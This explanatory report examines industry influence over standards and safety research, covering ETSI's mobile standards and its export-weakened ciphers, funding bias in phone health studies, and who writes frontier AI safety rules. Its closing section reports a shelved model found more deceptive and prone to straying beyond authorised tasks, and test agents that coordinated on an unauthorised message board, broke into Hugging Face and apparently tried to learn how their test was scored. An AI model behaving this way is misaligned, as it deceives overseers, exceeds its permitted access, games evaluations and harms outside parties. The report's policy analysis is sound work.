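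Some of them used that uncertainty to argue for their own side. Motorola, which backed TD-CDMA, told the meeting that the patent situation strongly favoured that design. The US company Qualcomm said it had a strong patent position in both designs but needed more time to investigate. Siemens replied that it had found no essential Qualcomm patents in TD-CDMA. The committee decided it couldn't go beyond ETSI's policy and left any further arrangements to the companies.

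The companies behind the compromise then promised guidelines that would result in "reasonable cost for the manufacturers". Users would benefit only if manufacturers passed the savings on. The European Commission's representative had given a more useful assurance by warning that competition law could apply if patent owners abused a dominant position. ETSI had no comparable power over its members.

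### Better technology or better connections?

A patented technology could enter a standard because it is good or because its owner has influence in the committee. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) cites a 2008 study by Aija Leiponen of proposals to 3GPP, the international body that took over ETSI's third-generation work. Leiponen found that a company's proposals did better if it had a stronger position in the network of industry alliances. Influence could explain this, but well-connected companies may also have better engineers, or use their alliances to learn what others need before writing a proposal.

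Rysman and Simcoe (2007), in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, looked at how often later patents cite those that companies have disclosed to standards bodies. Citations rise after the disclosure. This suggests that a committee's choice makes a patent more important, rather than merely recognising technology that was already important, although companies may also disclose patents just as interest in the technology is growing. Either way, companies have good reason to fight over whose technology a committee picks.

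### What the fighting costs in time

Simcoe measured the effect of such conflict at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet. The IETF began as a mostly academic and government group, but the share of participants from companies rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. Standards also took longer to develop over this period. Companies might have caused the delay by fighting for their own technology, or the work might have become harder.

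To separate these explanations, Simcoe compared two kinds of document that IETF working groups publish. Standards specify what manufacturers should build. The other documents only offer information or describe experiments, so companies have little to gain by blocking them. Both kinds go through the same publication process, so if harder technology or slow reviewers were the cause, both should have slowed down in much the same way.

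The data cover 3,521 drafts that working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe measured commercial interest as the percentage of email domains on each group's mailing list that belonged to companies, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. As this ratio rose, standards took longer but the other documents didn't. The table shows the extra delay per percentage point under different methods, and the total over the 30-point rise in company participation.

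| Method | Extra days per point | Delay from a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison of standards with other documents | 7.8 | 8 months |
| Allowing for lasting differences between working groups | 5.4 | 5 months |
| Correcting for drafts that may have changed from one kind to the other | 12.3 | 12 months |
| Standards alone | 4.2 | 4 months |

Even the lowest estimate is a noticeable delay, given that the average standard took 774 days. The exact size is uncertain, but all four methods show a delay. The final version of Simcoe's study appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2012.

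An email address is a crude measure of what someone wants. The study also measures how long committees took, not the quality of their standards. In Simcoe's model, delay can be useful because technology can improve while a committee argues, but it becomes excessive when the winner gains privately and can't easily compensate the losers. Patents alone had little measurable effect. Groups whose members owned many more patents took about 20 days longer, which could have been chance.

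Excluding companies wouldn't necessarily have made the IETF faster. The time gap between standards and other documents was about five months wider when an author came from a university or non-profit organisation. Simcoe suggests such authors have less to offer in a compromise, since they can't trade patent licences or support in another committee.

The idea of costly concessions helps to explain why ETSI's members reached agreement in Paris in one night, while JTC 21's argument over ISO/IEC 42001 held up part of Europe's AI standards for more than a year. ETSI's members had two bands of spectrum to divide, so each camp could gain something. Safety committees can't rely on that solution because, unlike dividing spectrum, splitting the difference over a safety limit may get people hurt.

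### Ciphers weaker than their keys

ETSI's security experts were designing a cipher in private while its members argued publicly over radio designs. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key. For at least two of ETSI's ciphers, the key's length was a badly misleading guide to the cipher's strength. A customer might reasonably have relied on it, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

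| Cipher | What it protected | Length of key | Actual strength | Reduction in keys to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | Data on GSM phones | 64 bits | About 40 bits | 17 million times fewer |
| TEA1 | Some TETRA radios | 80 bits | 32 bits | 280 trillion times fewer |

Beierle, Derbez and colleagues published the real strength of GEA-1, a GPRS cipher from 1998, in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021). They thought its weakness was very unlikely to be an accident, because none of the roughly one million similar designs they generated at random came close to being as weak. The design brief had called for a cipher that companies could export under the rules of the time. ETSI told reporters that it had followed export controls that limited GEA-1's strength.

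Phones also kept supporting GEA-1 after the reason for its weakness had passed. Governments relaxed many of their export limits around 2000, but ETSI didn't bar new phones from supporting the cipher until 2013, and the researchers still found it in several models released years after that.

TETRA is a radio standard for police, ambulance crews and operators of services such as railways and power grids. Of its several ciphers, TEA1 was the one meant for commercial users and wider export. ETSI gave the designs only to organisations that agreed to keep them secret. In 2023 Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, of the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, reported in *All Cops Are Broadcasting* that TEA1 reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which they called a backdoor.

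ETSI rejected the word, replying that it had developed the standard's security with national security agencies and that export rules determined the strength of the encryption. It also said that it knew of no case of anyone exploiting the weakness on a working network, and that it had already introduced newer ciphers. The absence of known cases is only modest reassurance, since someone can listen to radio traffic without leaving a trace.

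Export limits explain at least part of the weakness in both ciphers, so governments, like companies, can shape a standard to serve their own interests. Manufacturers also stood to gain, because they could sell the equipment in more countries. Giving public authorities more control over the text, the usual remedy for industry capture, wouldn't have helped here, since some of those authorities wanted weak encryption.

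Export rules don't explain why customers learned TEA1's real strength from outside researchers more than 20 years later. ETSI could have sold TEA1 as a 32-bit cipher, and a power company could then have added its own encryption or bought something else. Secrecy left customers relying on the stated key length and kept independent cryptographers from telling them it was wrong. In November 2023 ETSI announced that it would publish the TETRA ciphers, including the newer ones, and it released them the following year.

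## Did industry money distort research on mobile phones and health?

Like ETSI's customers, who couldn't tell how strong its ciphers were, people can't tell from using a phone whether its radio waves affect their health. They depend on researchers to find out, and phone companies have paid for a good deal of the research. The companies sometimes paid scientists directly and sometimes used a *funding firewall*, in which industry pays for research but has no say over its design, results or publication. Governments and charities paid for similar studies, so researchers can compare the results by funder.

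### Fifty-nine experiments

Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, compared the results of experiments by who had funded them. Of 222 candidates, 59 qualified as experiments that exposed volunteers to phone-like radio waves and measured things such as brain waves, memory, hormones or headaches. The reviewers recorded each experiment's funder and whether it reported at least one statistically significant effect, meaning a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if the radio waves did nothing. Two reviewers checked the abstracts without knowing the funder. The team left out an experiment funded by a company that sold shielding against radio waves, because its interest was opposite to the phone industry's.

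| Who paid | Experiments | Reported an effect | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Volunteers and assessors both blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alone | 12 | 4 (33%) | 0.11 (0.02–0.78) | 1 |
| Public bodies or charities | 11 | 9 (82%) | 1 (basis for comparison) | 3 |
| Industry and others | 14 | 10 (71%) | 0.56 (0.08–3.80) | 8 |
| Not stated | 22 | 17 (77%) | 0.76 (0.12–4.70) | 3 |

An *odds ratio* is one set of odds divided by another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Four experiments funded entirely by industry reported an effect and eight didn't, so the odds of reporting an effect were 4 to 8, or 0.5. For publicly funded experiments, the odds were 9 to 2, or 4.5. Dividing 0.5 by 4.5 gives an odds ratio of 0.11, meaning the odds were about nine times lower for the industry-funded experiments. The percentages of experiments reporting an effect differed less, by a factor of about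 two and a half.

The gap is large, but it is based on 23 experiments. If one more of the industry-funded ones had reported an effect, the 95% interval would have included 1. For mixed funding, the interval is so wide that the true odds could be much lower or much higher than for public funding.

Van Nierop, Röösli and colleagues (2010), in *Source of funding in experimental studies of mobile phone use on health*, added 75 newer experiments, this time judging them by their abstracts. Industry was the sole funder of only nine. These were again less likely to report an effect, with an odds ratio of 0.33, but the confidence interval of 0.04 to 3.06 is too wide to confirm much. Pooling the old and new experiments gave 0.55, also with an interval that included 1. The result became clear again only after the reviewers adjusted for year of publication, which gave 0.20 (0.05–0.85). That adjustment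 is reasonable, because older experiments reported more effects regardless of funder, and the industry-funded experiments in the first review were typically the oldest.

Companies could have produced this pattern without anyone faking a result, by leaving unwelcome findings unpublished or choosing to measure things that were unlikely to change. None of the 12 industry-funded experiments in the first review tested memory or other mental skills, whereas eight of the 14 with mixed funding did. But Huss and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for the type of outcome, so the choice of what to measure doesn't seem to explain it.

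### Who was right?

The gap doesn't show which experiments got the right answer, because a significant effect may be a false positive. The typical publicly funded experiment reported 10 outcomes. If radio waves did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰,

or 40%. The typical industry-funded experiment reported 17 or 18 outcomes, which raises the chance to about 59%. The actual figures were 82% and 33%, so publicly funded experiments found effects about twice as often as chance would explain, and industry-funded ones about half as often.

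Outcomes within one experiment tend to be related, which lowers both chance figures. This makes industry's 33% look less odd, but the 82% becomes harder to explain without a real effect or a flaw in the methods. Poor blinding is one possible flaw. A volunteer who feels the handset warm up may guess that it is on, and only three of the 11 publicly funded experiments blinded both the volunteers and the people assessing them. Huss and colleagues also point out that public bodies and charities might be more likely to fund researchers who expect to find harm.

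Van Nierop and colleagues found that the share of abstracts reporting an effect fell from 63% in the first review to 36% in the newer experiments. They suggest that better equipment may have removed some false positives. If so, many of the early industry-funded experiments may have been correct, even if their funders influenced which results were published.

### Britain's jointly funded programme

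In 2001 Britain set up the Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research programme (MTHR), which tested some of the same effects under stricter rules. Government and industry each paid half of the initial £7.36 million. According to MTHR's *Report 2007* (2007), an independent committee set the priorities, chose the projects and monitored them, so that no funder could influence the outcome. The committee included a representative of the World Health Organization. In its first call, the committee funded 16 of 82 proposals.

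The committee also commissioned its own test phone, modified from a commercial handset, so that different laboratories could give volunteers the same exposure. Each volunteer received three conditions in random order: a signal like a real phone's, a steady radio wave, and a sham with almost no signal. Researchers used the sham to test whether just wearing the device affected people, and the steady wave to test whether the pulses in a phone signal mattered. They selected the conditions with codes they couldn't interpret, so neither they nor the volunteers knew which condition was in use.

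None of the volunteer studies showed an effect on brain function. The programme also tested people who said phone signals made them ill, and found no convincing evidence that the signals caused their symptoms. One especially careful experiment on cells suggested that an effect reported earlier had been due to heating.

These results are better evidence than the early experiments, despite the industry money. A funder can't easily bias a measurement when nobody in the room knows whether the phone is transmitting. A funder could still benefit if researchers tested too few people to detect an effect, but the committee required every volunteer study to be large enough. Industry money may well have distorted what the early literature reported, but it probably didn't hide a serious short-term effect on the brain.

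### INTERPHONE

Cancer takes years to develop, so a short laboratory experiment can't show whether phones cause it. The INTERPHONE study, which began in 2000, compared people in 13 countries who had tumours with similar people who didn't. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, coordinated it.

Interphone's budget was €19.2 million, of which industry contributed €5.5 million, according to IARC's *Interphone study reports on mobile phone use and brain cancer risk* (2010). The European Commission contributed €3.74 million through the Fifth Framework Programme, which also funded FOSIE, according to *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*. Most of the rest came from national and local sources.

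Two trade associations gave €3.5 million of the industry money through the Union for International Cancer Control (UICC), which managed the funds and oversaw the science they paid for. Under the terms set out in IARC's *Funding*, the study group alone decided which analyses to run, how to interpret them and what to publish. The funders could learn the results no more than seven days before publication, in confidence and along with other organisations such as consumer groups.

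Interviewers asked people aged 30 to 59 about every phone they had used regularly. The main analysis, *Brain tumour risk in relation to mobile telephone use* (INTERPHONE Study Group, 2010), covered 2,708 people with glioma and 2,409 with meningioma, two types of brain tumour. Each of them was matched with at least one person without a tumour, called a *control*. The odds ratios compare regular users with everyone else.

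| Reported phone use | Glioma (95% interval) | Meningioma (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ever a regular user | 0.81 (0.70–0.94) | 0.79 (0.68–0.91) |
| Started at least 10 years earlier | 0.98 (0.76–1.26) | 0.83 (0.61–1.14) |
| 1,640 hours of calls or more (the top tenth of users) | 1.40 (1.03–1.89) | 1.15 (0.81–1.62) |

Taken literally, the first row means that phones protect people from brain tumours, which nobody in the study group considered plausible. Refusals to take part explain part of this result. Only 53% of the controls agreed to take part, compared with 64% of glioma patients and 78% of meningioma patients, and those who refused tended to use phones less. Suppose that phones have no effect and half the population uses them. If 55% of users but only 45% of non-users agree to be controls, while patients take part equally often whether they use phones or not, the odds ratio is 45/55,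 or 0.82. In reality, the study group estimated that refusals had lowered its odds ratios by 5% to 15%, which doesn't fully explain the first row.

The last row may instead overstate the risk. Ten glioma patients and no controls reported using a phone for at least 12 hours a day. When the researchers excluded everyone who reported more than five hours a day, the odds ratio for the heaviest users fell to 1.27, with a confidence interval that included 1. Patients may also search their memories harder than controls for a possible cause of their illness. Phone company records for some participants showed that patients overestimated their use more the further back they had to remember. Wild (2011) concluded in *IARC Report to the Union for International Cancer Control* that even these checks couldn't settle whether the raised risk was real.

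### Five years of argument

The INTERPHONE study group finished its interviews around 2005 but didn't publish its main results until May 2010. In *Reflections on the INTERPHONE Study of Cell Phones and Brain Cancer*, Bowman (2010) describes the five years of debate in between. Bowman, a US government scientist, had worked on another part of the study and wasn't directly involved in the debate.

One dispute was over a re-analysis that compared heavier users with light users instead of with people who had never been regular users. This should reduce the bias from refusals, if light and heavy users are about equally willing to take part. According to Bowman, the risk then rose smoothly with time spent on the phone. The two camps couldn't agree on what that meant, so they put the re-analysis in an online appendix. Microwave News, a specialist newsletter, complained in *Interphone Points to Long-Term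 Brain Tumor Risks; Interpretation Under Dispute* (2010) that the paper didn't discuss this analysis properly. The criticism is fair, because readers needed the re-analysis to judge the puzzling main result, though changing the comparison group after seeing the data is risky.

Elisabeth Cardis, who led the study, told the newsletter that she thought the results showed "a real effect". Anthony Swerdlow, from the British team, saw no reason for precautions. Swerdlow and another sceptical member, Maria Feychting, later helped write *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study*, which points out that most interviewers typed answers straight into a laptop. So nobody could check an absurd figure against a paper record.

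Industry money is a poor explanation for this split, since scientists in both camps worked under the same firewall. But the firewall left publication entirely to 21 scientists, with no deadline and apparently nobody who could break a deadlock. IARC's new director, Wild, made publication a priority, but Microwave News reported that ten months later there was still no date. If heavy use had turned out to be dangerous, people would have gone without a warning for years while the scientists argued over the wording.

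### The evidence on cancer since then

In 2011 IARC classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic", but later evidence has pointed against a link with cancer. A 2024 review commissioned by the WHO, which used much more data than IARC had, found no link between mobile phones and brain or other head cancers, according to ARPANSA (2024), the Australian radiation agency whose scientist led the review. It found no link even after ten or more years of use, and rated the evidence as of "moderate certainty", according to Inquirer's *No link between cell phone use, brain cancer*. A second review by the same scientist found no link between radio waves and leukaemia, lymphoma, or thyroid and mouth cancers, according to ARPANSA's *New study adds to evidence* (2025).

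Microwave News' *Decoding New WHO–ICNIRP Cancer Review* (2024) objected that many of the first review's authors had close ties to ICNIRP, the commission that recommends international exposure limits. PAN Europe made a similar complaint about EFSA's experts. The objection has some merit here too, since scientists close to ICNIRP may be reluctant to conclude that its limits are too lax, but it doesn't identify an error in the review. Animal experiments are a stronger reason to keep investigating. *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*, a paper critical of US policy, cites analyses concluding that these experiments are strong enough evidence for IARC to raise its classification. IARC's advisers have twice recommended a new evaluation as a high priority, but when that paper appeared in December 2025, the agency hadn't announced a date. The US government opened its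 own inquiry in September 2026, according to IFLScience's *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026).

Industry money can't easily explain the reassuring evidence on cancer. Huss and colleagues considered including studies of disease in the population, but found that public bodies had paid for practically all of them.

### What a firewall can and can't protect

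Scientists who take industry money through a firewall do sometimes publish results the industry won't like. INTERPHONE reported the raised risk among the heaviest phone users it studied, along with doubts about that finding. Van Nierop and colleagues also found two experiments in which a university acted as an intermediary between the researchers and their telecom sponsors, and both reported effects. These results are encouraging, but two experiments can't show that firewalls work in general, and researchers who insist on a firewall may be unusually independent to begin with.

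The case for keeping funders from choosing the research questions is at least as strong as the case for keeping them out of analysis and publication, because a sponsor can avoid bad news by paying only for harmless questions. INTERPHONE's terms protected the analysis and publication. MTHR's committee also chose the questions and the researchers, and could insist on blinding and adequate sample sizes. A future firewall between funders and researchers should combine that kind of committee with a publication deadline, and let scientists who disagree publish separate interpretations of the same data.

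Even a very good funding firewall controls only money, and a clause about scientific independence can't supply the data researchers need. INTERPHONE needed network operators' call records to check what people remembered about their phone use over longer periods. It obtained them for 508 people in three countries, less than 4% of its participants, and the records covered an average of two years. Nothing suggests that the operators were hiding anything, and old records may no longer have existed. But with complete records for everyone, the researchers could have settled much of the argument over memory.

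MTHR had an easier task because anyone can buy a phone and modify it. In the speed-limit example, the city's own test helped only because the manufacturer couldn't interfere with it. If a product runs only on its maker's computers, the maker can decide which version researchers test, how long they can test it and which records they can use. The maker could honour every term of a firewall and still end their access after an unwelcome result. Even researchers paid entirely from public funds would need a right of access that the maker can't withdraw.

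## Who writes the safety requirements for advanced AI today?

Companies write most of the detailed safety requirements for *advanced AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them. (An *agent* is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) Some governments now have laws on the subject, but these mostly require developers to have and follow a plan for managing the risks, and the developer decides much of what the plan contains.

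In a *safety framework*, an AI company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each company chooses the abilities, the tests and the result that would delay a release. By contrast, Boeing could propose how to test the 787's battery, but the FAA wrote the conditions the battery had to meet.

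A company can also change its own safety requirements. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reasonable argument for the clause is that one company's caution achieves little if customers move to a less careful rival. But the clause also means one careless company could lower the standard at several others.

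| Text | Who writes it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | The company | Not by itself, but California can fine large developers that break their own |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Member companies | No |
| Guidelines from CAISI, the US government's centre | Officials, with help from a consortium | No |
| Test reports from the UK AI Security Institute | Officials | No |
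| California's SB 53 | State legislators | Yes |
| The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | EU legislators | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | No, but it offers a way to comply with the AI Act |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes reports on how to test models and what a safety framework should contain. Only companies can join the Forum, whereas the aviation safety team CAST included a regulator, the FAA. The Forum's advice may still gain some legal weight, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks take account of "industry-consensus best practices".

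### Public testers and a law about promises

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the government renamed it and made it the industry's main contact for testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major models before and after release. NIST also set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to help develop guidelines. Britain's AI Security Institute runs similar model tests, also by agreement with the companies.

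Both institutes employ people who can examine a model, so they don't have to rely entirely on its maker's account. The FAA's engineers had the same advantage when they built their own fuel tank system. But the FAA could turn its results into a rule, and neither institute is a regulator. The institutes also depend on companies to give them access voluntarily.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a safety framework, follow it and report the most serious incidents to the state. California doesn't approve the frameworks, and a developer may change its own as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

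The law lets the state's attorney general enforce what was a voluntary promise, which is an improvement. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

### How the EU wrote its code

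The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms linked to the models' most advanced abilities. It leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code, as Euronews (2025) reported. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

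About a thousand participants began work in September 2024. They commented on three drafts, but the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups wrote the text. Unlike members of JTC 21, participants could not hold up the text, which probably helped the chairs finish in less than ten months. The chairs missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks but were still faster than JTC 21, whose first AI standard took nearly three and a half years.

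Companies had a different kind of power because signing was voluntary. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, Meta's top lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. A code that no major developer signed would have been nearly worthless, so the chairs had to consider what companies would accept as well as what was safe.

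In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among those that signed the finished code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all. (The more than 180 signatories in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

### One risk through four texts

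A model that helps employers choose staff or banks choose borrowers could discriminate against many people at once. The chairs changed their minds about how seriously developers had to take this risk.

| Text | Date | Treatment of large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Still on the list, but the chairs added a weaker category of risks to consider |
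| Third draft | March 2025 | Moved to the weaker category |
| Final code | July 2025 | Not one of the four risks every signatory must assess, but one to consider when looking for others |

The final code requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under the third draft, a developer had to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced abilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights group, objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. The final code is somewhat stronger because signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they are still the first to judge whether discrimination qualifies as one.

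Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change in confidential papers to EU governments, and used identical wording. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that they coordinated their positions. They might instead have copied the same trade association paper. In either case, officials shouldn't have counted the two requests as independent opinions.

The timing and the wording make industry influence plausible, but there was also a legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and even a small, simple hiring program can discriminate. The Act covers such programs in its rules for high-risk systems, but those rules won't apply to hiring until December 2027, so moving discrimination out of the code's compulsory list left a gap until then. A reasonable chair could have made this change without hearing from Google, so the case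 falls short of the proof Carpenter and Moss ask for.

The code addresses assurance more directly in its provisions on outside testing, which normally require a signatory to have independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk. A signatory is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The developer chooses the evaluators and sets the level of risk it considers acceptable, but it has to justify that level to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the companies.

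### Did developers get privileged access?

The chairs held separate workshops for companies that develop general-purpose models. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the invited organisations, which also included Mistral and other European developers. About 350 other organisations couldn't attend. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that those organisations didn't receive the minutes either, despite a promise to share them.

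In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions through an app and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and van der Geest says officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

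Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. That was true, but a few hours of discussion with the people writing the text probably give developers more influence than a large share of the seats in a meeting where nobody can speak.

The Commission had announced the workshops before drafting began, saying the code was mainly for developers. The AI Act also lets the AI Office invite developers to help write the code, and gives civil society a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the law hadn't required the Commission to include civil society. The chairs fairly described the third draft as a response to comments on the second, but that description doesn't explain why they accepted some comments and rejected others.

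Holding the workshops in private was easier to justify than withholding the minutes. A developer may need to explain in private why a test would reveal trade secrets or fail on a particular kind of model. But the chairs could have removed the trade secrets from the minutes and published the arguments, so that critics could answer them before the next draft.

The campaigners also objected to the three consultants who supported the AI Office. The first, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award and helped French companies adopt a Microsoft AI product. Accenture, a partner of several large developers, had bought the second, Intellera. Google, Meta and Microsoft each paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year to be members of the third, the think tank CEPS. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. They had no authority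 over the text, but by summarising hundreds of comments they could influence which ones the authors noticed.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the consultants. The Commission did not reply to the campaigners before they published. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the campaigners planned to take their complaint to the European Ombudsman.

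The evidence for unequal access is strong, even though several of the sources are anonymous and the campaigners wanted a stricter code. The evidence that access changed the outcome is weaker, because Google and Microsoft sent governments their request about discrimination in writing and might have succeeded without the workshops.

### A code the Commission says it can't edit

Another complaint led to a separate inquiry by the Ombudsman. The AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy they use to develop a general-purpose model. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the code's exemption for missing energy data violated the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

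The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission why it couldn't assess individual parts and how it would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act, a formal step that would give the code "general validity" across the EU.

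The Commission's answer matters for more than energy. It can restrict the legal effect of a harmonised standard if one part is inadequate. If it can only accept or reject a code in full, the drafters have a lot of freedom on smaller points, because officials are unlikely to reject an entire safety code over one exemption. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the end of the inquiry in October. The outcome was encouragement to the Commission to meet those objectives. The Ombudsman closed the separate inquiry into JTC 21 the following month.

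### From voluntary code to enforcement

The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the AI Office's new powers: it can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes, fine the developer and even require a company to withdraw a model.

Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected them either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

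Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company has met the law. The Commission describes the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research points out that only those standards provide a presumption of conformity. The AI Office can therefore still find a signatory's measures inadequate.

Officials are also explaining the code in more detail than the code itself provides. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Developers have to assign four jobs: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The report draws on practices from other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist. Guidance like this gives the Commission some influence over the requirements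 after all, much as EASA's guidance gives EASA influence in aviation.

Just before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety practices match the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). A close match could mean that OpenAI had improved its practices or that the chairs had written down what companies already did. Comparing OpenAI's framework from before September 2024 with the code and with its current framework would help show which happened.

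Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, credit the code with requiring extensive measures against misuse, which the AI Act covers relatively little. But they warn that developers' wide discretion could weaken the limits on agents. They also think the law assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for software that plans its own actions.

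### What studies of capture have measured

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy from universities, government and civil society. They counted a case as capture if industry influence led to a policy that harmed the public interest. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, they didn't require proof of intent.

| How industry influences policy | Interviews that mentioned it |
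|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers get | 9 |

The interviews are useful for deciding where to look. They suggest that choosing the questions may matter more than arguing over the answers. The choice of questions was also the most serious omission from the delivery-robot model. The interviews can't show how often these methods work, and the researchers didn't interview anyone from the industry. The study also predates SB 53 and the EU code.

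In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common involved arguments that regulation is unnecessary or stifles innovation, and ways of violating or getting around existing laws.

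This shows that reports of such behaviour are common, but not that each case changed a rule. A company may sincerely believe that a rule will slow innovation, and may be right. News articles also favour public arguments and scandals. A journalist is unlikely to hear about an engineer who persuades a committee to drop one test, so the method is likely to miss the influence that matters most in technical work.

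In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a hand-checked sample, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form.

In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources and universities cited between nine and ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Of the 779 organisations, 38 of several kinds accounted for 55% of all citations by organisations to their own work, and businesses weren't especially likely to cite themselves. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture.

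That conclusion goes too far. Wagner worried that companies would send more material than officials could read, but Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length and left out additional attachments. Suppose a company sends 100 pages with 40 citations, and a university sends ten pages with ten citations. The university cites more per page, but officials still have ten times as much to read from the company. Companies may also know things from their own unpublished tests that they can't cite.

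The study provides good evidence against the assumption that companies win arguments in public comments by supplying more published research. It can't show whether officials changed anything in response to the comments, partly because many of the proposals haven't yet led to a rule.

### Two tests of self-written rules

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

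This is good evidence that a company will sometimes enforce its own rules even when that means an expensive delay. A company that wrote its framework only for show would have released this product. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. The news reports gave the verdict and the general nature of the problem, but not the scores or the pass mark. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An outsider would need both models' results on the same tests to judge whether the model had improved or the standard had changed.

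In the other, less reassuring case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought that most were trying to learn how the test was scored.

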